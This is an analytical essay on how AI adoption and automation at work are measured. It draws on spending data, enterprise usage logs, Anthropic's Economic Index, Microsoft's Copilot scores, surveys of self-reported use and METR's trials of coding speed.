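Recent figures also change after publication. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that spending per employee in the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. But the July figure had first appeared as about $7,400 and rose when late transactions arrived. If the August figure rises by the same proportion, the fall shrinks to less than 3%. Kharazian also points out that August is a holiday month for engineers. The apparent decline was therefore weak evidence that demand for AI had peaked, and spending reached a new high in October.

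### What falling prices do

Spending records can understate growth in AI use because the price of AI has fallen quickly. Ramp's average price for a million tokens peaked at $1.15 in March 2026 and fell to $0.68 by September, a decline of 41%. At those prices, a company that spent $1,150 in each of the two months would have bought 1 billion tokens in March and 1.7 billion in September. Its use would have risen by 70% with no change in its spending.

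Among Ramp's customers in October, spending on tokens grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, while the average price fell by 21%. Dividing spending by price implies that the number of tokens rose by more than a quarter in a month. Analysts who forecast takeoff from AI companies' revenue face the same problem, because falling prices can hide growth in use.

Token counts are an imperfect substitute for spending data. The average price per token falls when vendors cut their rates and when customers switch to less capable models. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% a few weeks later, and some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default. Agents also reread the same material many times. Vendors store this text and charge less for processing it again, and Ramp treats these cached tokens as a proxy for agent use. More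 agent use can therefore lower the average price and raise the token count without a matching rise in finished work.

A few firms dominate all of these totals. On Ramp, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Total spending mostly reflects the budgets of software teams, and a sharp change in another department's use would barely change it.

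Token records are also time-stamped, which allows a rough test of how much AI runs without people. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for one seventh of the week's tokens, or 14.3%. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions (6.5%). Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

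The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. If an engineer leaves an agent running unattended from Tuesday morning to Tuesday evening, every token still falls on a working day. The trend is also hard to take literally. If human-directed use follows the card pattern and autonomous use is spread evenly over the week, the Sunday shares imply that autonomous use fell from about 42% of all tokens to none within three quarters, while coding agents were becoming more common. More likely, heavy users at start-ups who worked on weekends became a smaller part of the data as ordinary offices joined. The test is good evidence against software factories that run day and night on a large scale, but it provides little evidence of how much work people hand over during the day.

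### Inside ChatGPT Enterprise accounts

Vendors can see how customers use a product after buying it. The most detailed study of this kind is by Chatterji and colleagues, who are OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Their weekly data cover organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. An organisation enters the data in the week it adopts and stays while its workspace is active, even in weeks when nobody uses it. Automated classifiers sorted the messages, and no researcher read individual customers' messages for the study.

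Token output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from organisations that had already adopted by June 2025. The researchers followed these organisations and found that their output grew almost fourfold. If total output was 1 in June 2025, it rose by 6 to reach 7, and these organisations contributed almost 3 of the 6 by growing from 1 to almost 4.

Use accelerated in early 2026 in every group of adopters, whether they had joined months or years before. If organisations had just needed time to learn, each group would have accelerated a similar length of time after it adopted. The shared date suggests a change that affected all customers, such as better models. Almost all the tokens came from ChatGPT and related non-agent tools, so the growth does not measure the spread of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

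To find out which firms adopt, the researchers matched customer accounts to Compustat, a database of public companies' financial accounts. They used a random sample of the matched customers to protect commercially sensitive information. The data cover 417 US public companies with usage records and 11,784 public companies without a matched ChatGPT Enterprise account. The researchers excluded known customers of OpenAI's other products from the comparison group.

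Adopters are much larger than non-adopters. In 2024 their median revenue was $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million, and their median workforce was 2,934, compared with 424. Companies in the top 5% by revenue within their industry were 11.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted than the rest. The size of that gap depends partly on how many customers OpenAI chose to sample, so its direction is more reliable than the exact figure.

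Firms that had invested more in their organisation were also more likely to adopt AI. The researchers measured this investment by adding up past spending on administration, sales and management, giving older spending less weight, and dividing the total by the number of employees. They fixed the measure at 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so adoption cannot have caused it. The association halves and loses statistical significance when they exclude technology and research-intensive industries. The result fits the view that firms need capable managers and good processes before AI is useful, but does not establish it.

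Larger companies are more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but among companies that have it, the larger ones send fewer messages and have fewer weekly users per employee. Ramp's spending figures show the same pattern in a very different set of firms. This is partly because a company of 50,000 counts as an adopter even if only one department runs a pilot, which adds little to average use per employee.

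The study examines use within 1,764 organisations six months after they adopted the product. At the average firm, managers and directors make up about 24% of weekly users, and engineers and technical staff about 11%. Early-career workers are only 7% of users, but they send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives send fewer. The researchers do not know how many employees each group has, so they cannot tell whether junior staff are more likely to use AI. The sample includes only organisations with an active workspace at six months, so it leaves out those that had already stopped using the product.

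The non-adopter group is another weak point, because a company without a ChatGPT Enterprise account may rely entirely on Claude or Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software. The researchers acknowledge this and expect it to make the measured differences between adopters and non-adopters too small.

### From accounts to working habits

Okta provides the single login through which employees reach their company's software, so its records cover several vendors. It analysed the login records of more than 20,000 organisations between June 2022 and June 2026. In March 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of organisations with an account, and a month later it also led in monthly active users. Ramp's payment data show the same change of leader in the spring, which supports the finding because the two companies collect their data in unrelated ways.

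Okta's records also show that the number of accounts and the number of users can differ widely. Anthropic had almost half as many accounts as Microsoft 365 but less than a tenth as many monthly users. However, anyone who opens a Word document through Microsoft 365 counts as a user, whether or not they use AI, so the comparison reflects the reach of office software more than AI use among Microsoft's customers.

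The number of active users can be a poor measure of how much people use an AI tool. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, notes that Microsoft's dashboard counts a person as an active Copilot user after one intentional action in 28 days. That measure counts an employee who tries the assistant twice a week the same as one whose whole job has changed. Microsoft's more detailed method has five tiers. It classes people as habitual users if they used Copilot in at least nine of the previous twelve weeks, and as power users if they also averaged at least 15 actions a week. Young cites data from ActivTrak, a company that monitors workplace computers, in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. In another ActivTrak analysis, 82% of users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% came to use it consistently in their work.

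Young proposes measuring this progress from the logs that workplace AI systems already produce. The method uses published thresholds for employees' behaviour to place a group in one of five stages (Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed). It is used only for teams, never individuals, partly because employees who feel watched may change how they use the tools. If a team stalls between two stages, managers can look for the cause there.

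The evidence for the method is limited so far. Young tested the software on artificial populations, one healthy and the others built to fail in five known ways, and it told them apart. The test shows that a computer can derive the stages from logs, but not that a real team in the Embed stage works differently from one in the Attempt stage. Young presents the thresholds as proposals that still need testing against outcomes in real companies.

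## What do the contents of AI conversations show about automation?

Account records show how much an organisation uses AI, but not how its staff divide the work with it. AI developers study this by analysing the conversations themselves. The best-known results come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic has published since early 2025. The percentage of conversations on Claude's website classed as automation rose from 41% in December 2024 to 49% in August 2025, then fell to 45% in November. Meanwhile, coding work was moving from the website to agents, which people supervise less closely. The share of all work that Claude users hand over has therefore probably grown, even though the website figure fell after August.

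### How Anthropic sorts a conversation

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) set out the original method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, using one million conversations from a single week in December 2024 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The sample covered free accounts and the Pro plan for individuals, but not company accounts. The chat series still covered only individual plans in November 2025, so it excludes employees who use Claude through an employer's subscription. In September 2025 Anthropic added a separate sample of API traffic, which mostly comes from businesses and software developers.

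Anthropic's researchers do not read the sampled conversations. A system called Clio has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one and releases only totals. A task appears in the results only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts involve it. The paper on the system, *Clio* (2024), notes that identifying details could still appear in the results if several safeguards fail together, and that totals could reveal something sensitive about a community without revealing anything about any one person.

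Claude first screens out conversations that have nothing to do with any occupation. A conversation passes even if Claude judges only that it "possibly" involves an occupational task. Planning your own diet counts, for example, because dietitians plan diets for a living. About 23% of the conversations that passed the screen in the first sample were not for work.

Claude then matches each remaining conversation to one of the 19,530 tasks in O\*NET. Because the full list is too long for one prompt, the researchers had Claude arrange the tasks in a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top and 474 narrower ones below. Claude picks the best match at each level. A conversation about a crashing script might go from information technology to programming and debugging, and from there to the task of modifying existing software to correct errors. When several occupations share a task, the researchers divide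 its conversations equally among them. The occupations in the results are therefore those that usually do such work, which may not include the user's own.

A separate question sorts conversations into five interaction types.

| Type | Counts as | Typical example | Most common in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user asks Claude to reformat a document | Writing, business email, homework problems |
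| Feedback loop | Automation | The user pastes in one error message after another | Coding and debugging |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user asks for a draft strategy, then for changes | Web design, CVs, professional writing |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks how neural networks work | General education |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check a database query | Translation |

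These types describe the form of a conversation and are weak evidence of its effect on anyone's job. A user who spends an hour pasting error messages counts as automating, although they were busy throughout. Asking for an explanation of neural networks counts as augmentation, even though the answer may replace an hour with a paid tutor.

The distinction between feedback loops and task iteration is also unclear. Handa and colleagues defined feedback loops by feedback from the environment, such as an error message. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That is hard to tell apart from asking for changes to a draft strategy, which counts as augmentation.

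### How often the classifier is wrong

Handa and colleagues checked Claude's labels by hand for 150 conversations that users had sent in as feedback, which company policy allows them to read. They judged the O\*NET task acceptable in 86% of the conversations and the interaction type the best choice in 90.7%. With so few conversations, the second figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Reviewing existing labels also usually produces more agreement than labelling independently.

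If every error went in the same direction, the automation share could be wrong by about 9 percentage points. The real error is probably smaller, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel and confusing directive conversations with feedback loops doesn't change the share. A steady bias would also have little effect on the trend.

Changing the classifier matters more, and Anthropic has done so repeatedly to keep up with its own models. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares how two versions of Claude classified the same August 2025 conversations. Sonnet 4 classed 49% of them as automated, and the older Sonnet 3.7 classed 45%. This 4-point difference is about as large as the changes in the automated share from one edition of the report to the next.

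### What moved the chat series

| Conversations from | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

The last two columns do not add up to 100% because 3% to 4% of conversations fit none of the five types. Handa and colleagues originally reported the first split as 43% and 57%, apparently after leaving out these conversations.

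The rise in directive conversations to 39% attracted attention because automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. The directive share rose by 12 points, but automation as a whole rose by 8, because feedback loops fell from about 14% of conversations to 10% over the same months. Part of the rise may come from the newer classifier, since the older one put automation at 45%. Appel and colleagues ruled out a change in the mix of tasks as the cause, because directive use increased across a wide range of occupations.

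Better models explain part of what remains. The share of tasks that create new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share that fix errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. If a program works the first time, the user has no error message to paste back, so a conversation that would have counted as a feedback loop counts as directive.

Appel and colleagues also suggested that users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks, but later evidence counts against this. Anthropic (2026) found that, in conversations from February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than other users to hand over a task outright and more likely to refine the result with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that people who found Claude disappointing had already left the experienced group. The comparison still makes an influx of newcomers a better explanation for the August figure than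 growing experience.

In *Economic primitives*, its report on the November 2025 data, Anthropic (2026) suggested that new product features had encouraged collaboration. By then, Claude could create files, remember earlier conversations and follow stored instructions for a user's routine work. The return to augmentation fits that account, since it appeared across many occupations and came mainly from task iteration. But Anthropic had also replaced Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier. It calls the effect of such changes modest, yet the automation share fell by 4 points, as much as the gap between the two classifiers in August. Anthropic concludes that the August spike overstated the speed of a real trend towards automation, which is a sensible reading of three uneven data points.

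Augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again in February 2026, with small increases in learning and validation. By then, personal conversations had risen from 35% to 42% of the total, and coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. New sign-ups had brought in more casual users, who asked about sports results and the weather. These questions may well count as learning. If so, the augmentation share rose without any change in how people work. But newcomers also delegate more than experienced users, which should have raised the automation share and probably hid part of the shift toward augmentation.

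### Why business traffic became less automated

Among API customers, 77% of use was automated in August 2025 and about three quarters in November. These figures probably overstate how much of companies' use is automated, because each API record contains a single prompt and its response, with no link to earlier exchanges. A long discussion between a person and Claude can therefore appear as a series of unrelated instructions.

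Anthropic reports that automation in the API sample "decreased sharply" in the three months to February 2026. The drop probably reflects a change in the traffic, because Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sample as programmers moved their work to it from the chat website. Businesses are unlikely to have begun supervising automated tasks such as invoicing more closely in so short a time.

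When programmers move coding sessions from chat to Claude Code on the API, the automated share of API sessions can fall even though automation increases. Suppose 77 of 100 API sessions are automated. Programmers then move 50 coding sessions from chat, where they automated 20 of them, to Claude Code, where they automate 30. The API share falls from 77% to 71% (107 of 150), although the programmers now automate 50% more sessions than before.

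### When the chat share falls and the total rises

The automated share of chats can move in the opposite direction from the overall automated share for the same reason. Suppose 90% of a developer's sessions are chats, of which 45% are automated, and 10% are agent sessions, of which 80% are automated. The overall share is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 80, or 48.5%. Later, chats and agent sessions each make up half of the total, and the automated share of chats has fallen to 42%. The overall share is now 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 80, or 61%.

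Automation fell by 3 points in the chat series but rose by 12.5 points overall. If the mix of products had stayed the same, the total would have fallen to 45.8%, so the shift to agents added about 15 points. Weighting by hours would probably add more. At the pump maker described earlier, agents accounted for one eighth of sessions but six sevenths of the hours.

Shares also don't show growth in volume. If the number of chats doubled while the automated share fell from 49% to 45%, the number of automated chats would still rise by 84%. Measuring how much work people hand over to AI requires counts for every product, but Anthropic's published series consist mostly of shares.

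### The June 2026 edition

Anthropic's latest update of the Index, dated 26 June 2026, samples some conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each drew on a seven-day sample. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, a day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Every seven-day sample includes a weekend, but it may also happen to include a tax deadline or a school holiday. With daily data, researchers can begin to separate such events from a trend.

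The June edition also classifies what each conversation produced. About 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had an identifiable output. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. The type of output helps in interpreting the automation share, because a user who asks for a report has delegated writing that somebody would otherwise have to do, while a user who asks for a recipe may have delegated nothing.

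Anthropic also rates Claude's autonomy, or how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) introduced in *Economic primitives*. Autonomy differs from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user does nothing more, but it leaves Claude far fewer decisions than a request for a website. In February 2026 users gave Claude slightly more autonomy than in November, even though automation did not increase.

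Claude Code had a higher autonomy rating than chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two thirds of that difference is because people delegate more of the same task in Claude Code, and the rest is because they use it for different things. Claude Code also runs more often on Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time (54% of sessions, against 10%), but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the smaller Sonnet models. The product apparently matters more than the model, which supports the idea that people delegate more as they move from chat to agents.

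The median blog post, as described earlier, took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. This is the clearest case, because people make similar requests in both places. Some of the difference may come from work the logs do not record. Claude Code can save a draft on the user's computer, where the user may rewrite it in an ordinary editor, and many users prepare instruction files in advance. People who write blog posts in a programming tool are also unusual. But editing habits alone cannot explain a gap this large.

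More delegation does not always mean less human effort. Conversations that match the highest-paid third of occupations contain 1.53 times as many user turns as those that match the lowest-paid third, and Claude writes 1.34 times as much in each turn.

### Observed exposure

Observed exposure is a score for each occupation based on these conversations. Anthropic starts with O\*NET's list of the occupation's tasks and keeps those that a language model could in theory speed up. It then checks which of these appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. Finally, it averages the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time and counting augmentative use at half weight.

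Suppose an office clerk spends 50% of the day entering invoices, 30% writing letters and 20% answering the telephone. Companies automate invoice entry through the API, people write letters together with Claude, and nobody uses Claude to answer the telephone. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65%.

A task counts toward the score once it passes the threshold, whether one clerk in a hundred automates it or nearly all of them do, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI does 65% of clerks' work. The score shows that somebody already uses Claude for such work, which is stronger evidence than a judgement that a model could do it. It does not estimate how many clerks have changed the way they work.

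The score also depends on who Claude's customers are. Computer and mathematical tasks make up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai and nearly half of API traffic, which is partly why programmers have the highest score. If an insurance company's staff did half their work with Microsoft's Copilot and never used Claude, their use would add nothing to the score for insurance jobs. About 30% of US workers are in occupations with a score of zero. A zero is plausible for cooks and lifeguards, but for some other jobs it may only mean that the workers use another product.

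Estimates of how many occupations use AI also depend on the size of the sample. Handa and colleagues counted a task as present if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from five accounts, and found that 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. A sample twice as large would contain more tasks above that threshold even if nobody used AI any differently. Anthropic's later figure of 49% combines tasks from successive editions, so it cannot fall. It hardly moved between November 2025 and February 2026, because almost every task in the February sample had appeared before. The range of tasks for which people use Claude may be levelling off, but use is uneven across them. In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) found that 5% of tasks accounted for 59% of use in the first Index data.

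### How Microsoft measured Copilot

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between January and September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the other half came from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

They assigned each conversation every relevant entry from a list of 332 broader work activities, which many occupations share, instead of a single O\*NET task. They also labelled the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If somebody asks how to repair a leaking tap, the goal is a repair and the AI's action is teaching. The average conversation had about three activities for the user's goals and six for the AI's actions, and in 40% of conversations the two lists did not overlap.

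This separation exposes a weakness in the Index's two categories. When someone asks how neural networks work, the Index classifies the conversation as augmentation because the user is learning. In Microsoft's method, the same conversation is also evidence that AI can do part of a teacher's job. Because the Index classifies conversations only from the user's side, it can miss that AI is replacing one person's work while supporting another's.

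Tomlinson and colleagues then calculated an "AI applicability score" for each occupation *i*. For user goals, the formula is a<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> 1[f<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0.0005] × c<sub>j</sub> × s<sub>j</sub> × w<sub>ij</sub>, where *j* runs over the occupation's work activities.

- f<sub>j</sub> is the activity's share of Copilot use, and the bracket equals 1 if that share is at least 0.05% and 0 otherwise.
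- c<sub>j</sub> is the share of its conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task.
- s<sub>j</sub> is the share in which Copilot could help with at least a moderate part of the activity.
- w<sub>ij</sub> is the importance of the activity to the occupation.

An activity with a weight of 0.4, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope share of 0.5 adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 to the score. The researchers repeat the calculation for the AI's actions and average the two results. Because usage affects the score only through a threshold, the ranking of occupations is more reliable than any individual score, as with observed exposure.

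In the study, people used Copilot most often and most successfully to gather, write and explain information. Computing, sales and office occupations scored highest. In occupations with much physical work, such as repair and food preparation, AI mostly assisted, while in media and finance it was more likely to do the task itself. The scores correlated at 0.73 with ratings of what language models could do in theory, but at only 0.13 with wages. Use became more varied during the nine months, as the number of user goals needed to cover 75% of activity rose from 20 to 28.

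Tomlinson and colleagues tested their classifier more strictly than Anthropic did. People labelled 195 conversations independently, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the model. If a person and the model each pick three of the 332 activities, a kappa of 0.40 means that they share about 1.2 of their three choices on average. They still agree on about 99% of the individual yes-or-no decisions, because almost all activities are irrelevant to any given conversation. The percentage of agreement can therefore be high even when the labels are quite uncertain. The classifier that judged whether Copilot completed a task did worse. In a separate check on other data, its kappa with people was 0.29 and 0.12, compared with 0.25 between two people.

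Other developers' data fit the same framework. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, Google's AI & Economy ATLAS matches Gemini use to O\*NET tasks as the Index does, and recent studies of ChatGPT conversations use Microsoft's list of work activities but do not score occupations. Anthropic added measures of success and scores for occupations after Microsoft's study appeared. These data don't yield a common automation share because the developers classify different products, users and years. The Copilot data are also from 2024, before coding agents were common, and cover a free consumer chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how people delegate work now.

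### What conversation logs leave out

No log shows whether anyone used the output. Handa and colleagues could not observe whether people copied code into a program, checked an answer elsewhere or ignored it. They suspect that users often edit responses outside the chat window, which would make augmentation more common than the figures suggest. Delegated tasks can also fail. In November 2025 Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of chat conversations but only 49% of API records, although many API records are fragments of longer jobs and may not show how the job ended.

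Logs also contain no record of the work that people did without AI, so they cannot show what share of work involves it. If lawyers' share of Claude conversations doubled, they might be using AI for twice as much of their work, or they might have twice as much work. In November 2026 Anthropic compared researchers' use of Claude with how they spend their working time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but an estimated 27.6% of their time. Relative to the time they spend on each activity, researchers thus use Claude more for analysis than for their other work. The percentages do not show how many of the hours spent on analysis involve Claude. Measuring that would require asking the researchers or recording their working day.

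Finally, each developer sees only its own customers, so those who move to a rival drop out of its data. If many programmers left Claude Code for OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's automation figures would probably fall even if the programmers delegated as much as ever. Anthropic's API sample also misses some use of Claude itself, because it excludes requests that arrive through other providers.

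## How closely do people's reports match measured use and measured speed?

Logs don't record how much work people do without AI, so researchers also have to ask them. People may misstate how much they use AI, which researchers can check against logs. They may also misjudge how much faster AI makes them, which usually takes an experiment to check. Most of the gap between worker and firm surveys comes from differences in wording and weighting rather than from these errors.

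People seem fairly accurate about whether they use AI, and less accurate about how often and for what. They are poor judges of how it affects their speed. In the best-known trial, software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Reported use and logged use

Reported and measured use match most closely in an experiment with students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares students who had a ChatGPT account and permission to use it for a learning task with students who had to work without AI. The share using AI was 65.9 percentage points higher in the first group according to account activity and 60.9 points higher according to the students themselves, so about one user in thirteen did not report using it. These students had little reason to hide their use because they had permission.

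Frequency of use is harder to report accurately. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft, 731 of whom let the researchers see their usage records. Among those without staff to manage, 62% said they used generative AI daily or almost daily. The rank correlation between reported frequency and the number of queries in each person's Microsoft 365 Copilot log was 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both sources rank people in the same order. The reports therefore matched measured use only loosely.

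Some of this mismatch comes from how use was measured, not from faulty memory. The question covered all generative AI tools, while the logs covered one. Most people also chose the top category, which does not distinguish five queries a day from fifty. The correlation is therefore better evidence of how much detail a frequency question can capture than of how honestly people answer it.

Research on older technology suggests that the error also depends on whether people report time or number of uses. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites a study in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site and underestimated how often they visited. If AI users make the same mistakes, surveys will overstate hours of use, including the average of 1.5 hours a week that executives reported, and understate the number of sessions.

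People know least about how they use AI. In the student experiment, self-reports and logs were similar for most purposes, but students reported using ChatGPT to draft (17%) or edit (14%) text less often than the logs showed. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. They counted how often people asked a model to make a personal judgement or decision for them, such as whether to leave a job, instead of asking for information to help them decide. Participants underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis. The sample is small and the questions were personal, but the distinction resembles the one between automation and augmentation, so workers may be just as unaware of how much they hand over to AI.

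Developers may also overlook changes in their own work. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of logs, about 152 million recorded actions, from the programming software of 400 AI users and 400 non-users. The AI users wrote and deleted much more code, relied more on code from outside sources and switched context more often. In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, most reported higher productivity but little change in anything else. The survey covered different people from the logs, so the study cannot show that any individual was mistaken.

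### Students who hide AI use and employees who advertise it

Some people misreport their AI use on purpose. *Underreporting of AI use* notes that surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points, and tests whether embarrassment explains the difference. The researchers asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, because people may describe behaviour in others that they would not admit to. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, co-author Alex Imas says that about 60% admitted using AI, but the figure they gave for other students was almost 90%. The median answer for other students was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for the student's own use was zero to one day.

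Students may also overestimate how much others use AI, as KQED points out, in which case the 30-point gap exaggerates the underreporting. People can judge others differently from themselves even when there is nothing to be ashamed of. In Anthropic's survey of its users, for example, respondents worried more about their colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own. The 5-point gap in the student experiment suggests that underreporting is small when AI is allowed, but it could be much larger where AI counts as cheating.

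Employees at Microsoft, by contrast, face pressure to show that they use AI. Of the managers surveyed by Ulloa and colleagues, 68% said they encouraged their staff to use it, and one respondent complained of colleagues "flooding channels with the slightest possible AI experience to appear relevant". Employees in such a company have reason to overstate their use. When a worker survey shows rising AI use, part of the rise may therefore come from people who used AI all along and have become more willing to admit it.

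### The survey linked to Claude sessions

Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 that can be used to compare people's answers with their own use of Claude. The company invited a random sample of users and linked their answers to up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June. After it excluded people with fewer than five sessions, about 9,700 respondents remained.

Respondents estimated how many of the tasks in their job AI could already complete without human help, choosing one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". Anthropic calls the answer reported exposure and compares it with observed exposure for each occupation. The two rise together, but reported exposure is consistently higher. It is lower than theoretical exposure, the share of tasks that a language model could in principle speed up.

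Reported exposure can exceed observed exposure without anyone exaggerating, because survey respondents estimate what AI could do, while the logs record what people have done with it. For example, a bookkeeper may believe AI could handle most of the job but hand over only the invoices because the employer requires checks on everything else. That bookkeeper's answer raises reported exposure without raising observed exposure. Observed exposure is also lower because augmentative use gets half weight and the logs exclude other companies' products.

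Anthropic's own explanations are that few people do every task that O\*NET lists for their occupation, and that the survey disproportionately reaches people who use AI more. These two effects probably work together. Suppose an occupation has ten equally time-consuming tasks and Claude users have automated four of them, so its observed exposure is 40%. A worker who does only those four tasks and one other would correctly answer 80%. That worker is also more likely to use Claude, and so to receive the survey, than a colleague who does only the other six tasks.

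The sample overrepresents managers, who make up 23% of respondents but 7% of US jobs, as well as the computer and mathematical workers noted earlier (about 30% of respondents). Only 12% of respondents are women. After adjusting for occupation, Anthropic found that the automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower in women's sessions than in men's. If women made up half of the sample and this difference held, the average automation share would fall by 0.38 × 7.3, or nearly 3 points.

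The answers also vary with people's work experience and how they use AI. People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of tasks that AI can do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Many of the experienced workers said that AI lacks the judgement and knowledge of context that their work needs. People who hand over whole tasks in a larger share of their sessions also report higher exposure. They may have learned what Claude can do by handing tasks over, or they may have handed tasks over because they already believed it could do them. One survey wave cannot separate these explanations, but surveying the same people again could.

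Expectations for the next year vary much less. Close to six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the share of tasks AI will be able to do in 12 months, and people in highly exposed occupations expected about the same increase as everyone else.

In the same survey, 86% of respondents said AI had made them faster, 82% said it had widened the range of work they could do, and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work. Claude's logs cannot confirm any of this because they do not record how long the work would have taken without Claude.

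### What trials of coding speed found

The standard way to measure that time is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns who may use AI, or for which tasks. In an early trial, GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, asked 95 developers to write a small web server. Those with Copilot finished 55% faster, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). Participants underestimated the benefit at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). But the task suited the tool because it took about two hours and involved no existing code. A later field experiment in three organisations found roughly half the effect, with the largest gains among less experienced developers.

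METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 under conditions closer to real work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

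AI slowed the developers down, but after the work was done they still estimated that it had saved 20% of their time, an error of about 40 percentage points. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with it, and the developer thought it had taken 80.

One reason developers overestimate the time AI saves them may be that they notice the typing it saves but not all the time they lose. In the JetBrains logs that Sergeyuk and colleagues studied, AI users deleted more code and switched context more often, but developers in the survey perceived little change in either. This does not explain why participants in the Copilot trial erred in the other direction, but they had little old code to understand and few suggestions to check against it.

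The two trials show that people can overestimate or underestimate their own speed-up, so no standard correction will convert reported speed-ups into actual ones.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so METR began a second trial in August 2025. It collected more than 800 tasks across 143 software projects from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimated in a February update that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero effect.

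METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the trial required people to do about half of their tasks without AI. More developers than before refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

An example shows why this makes the speed-up look too small. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and three that take 10 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 44 hours to 19.3, a saving of 56%. The real bias is probably far smaller, since METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks are missing.

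METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This conclusion depends on a judgement about which error is largest, because other problems could have pushed the result in either direction. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Those who ran several agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. It believes developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much faster.

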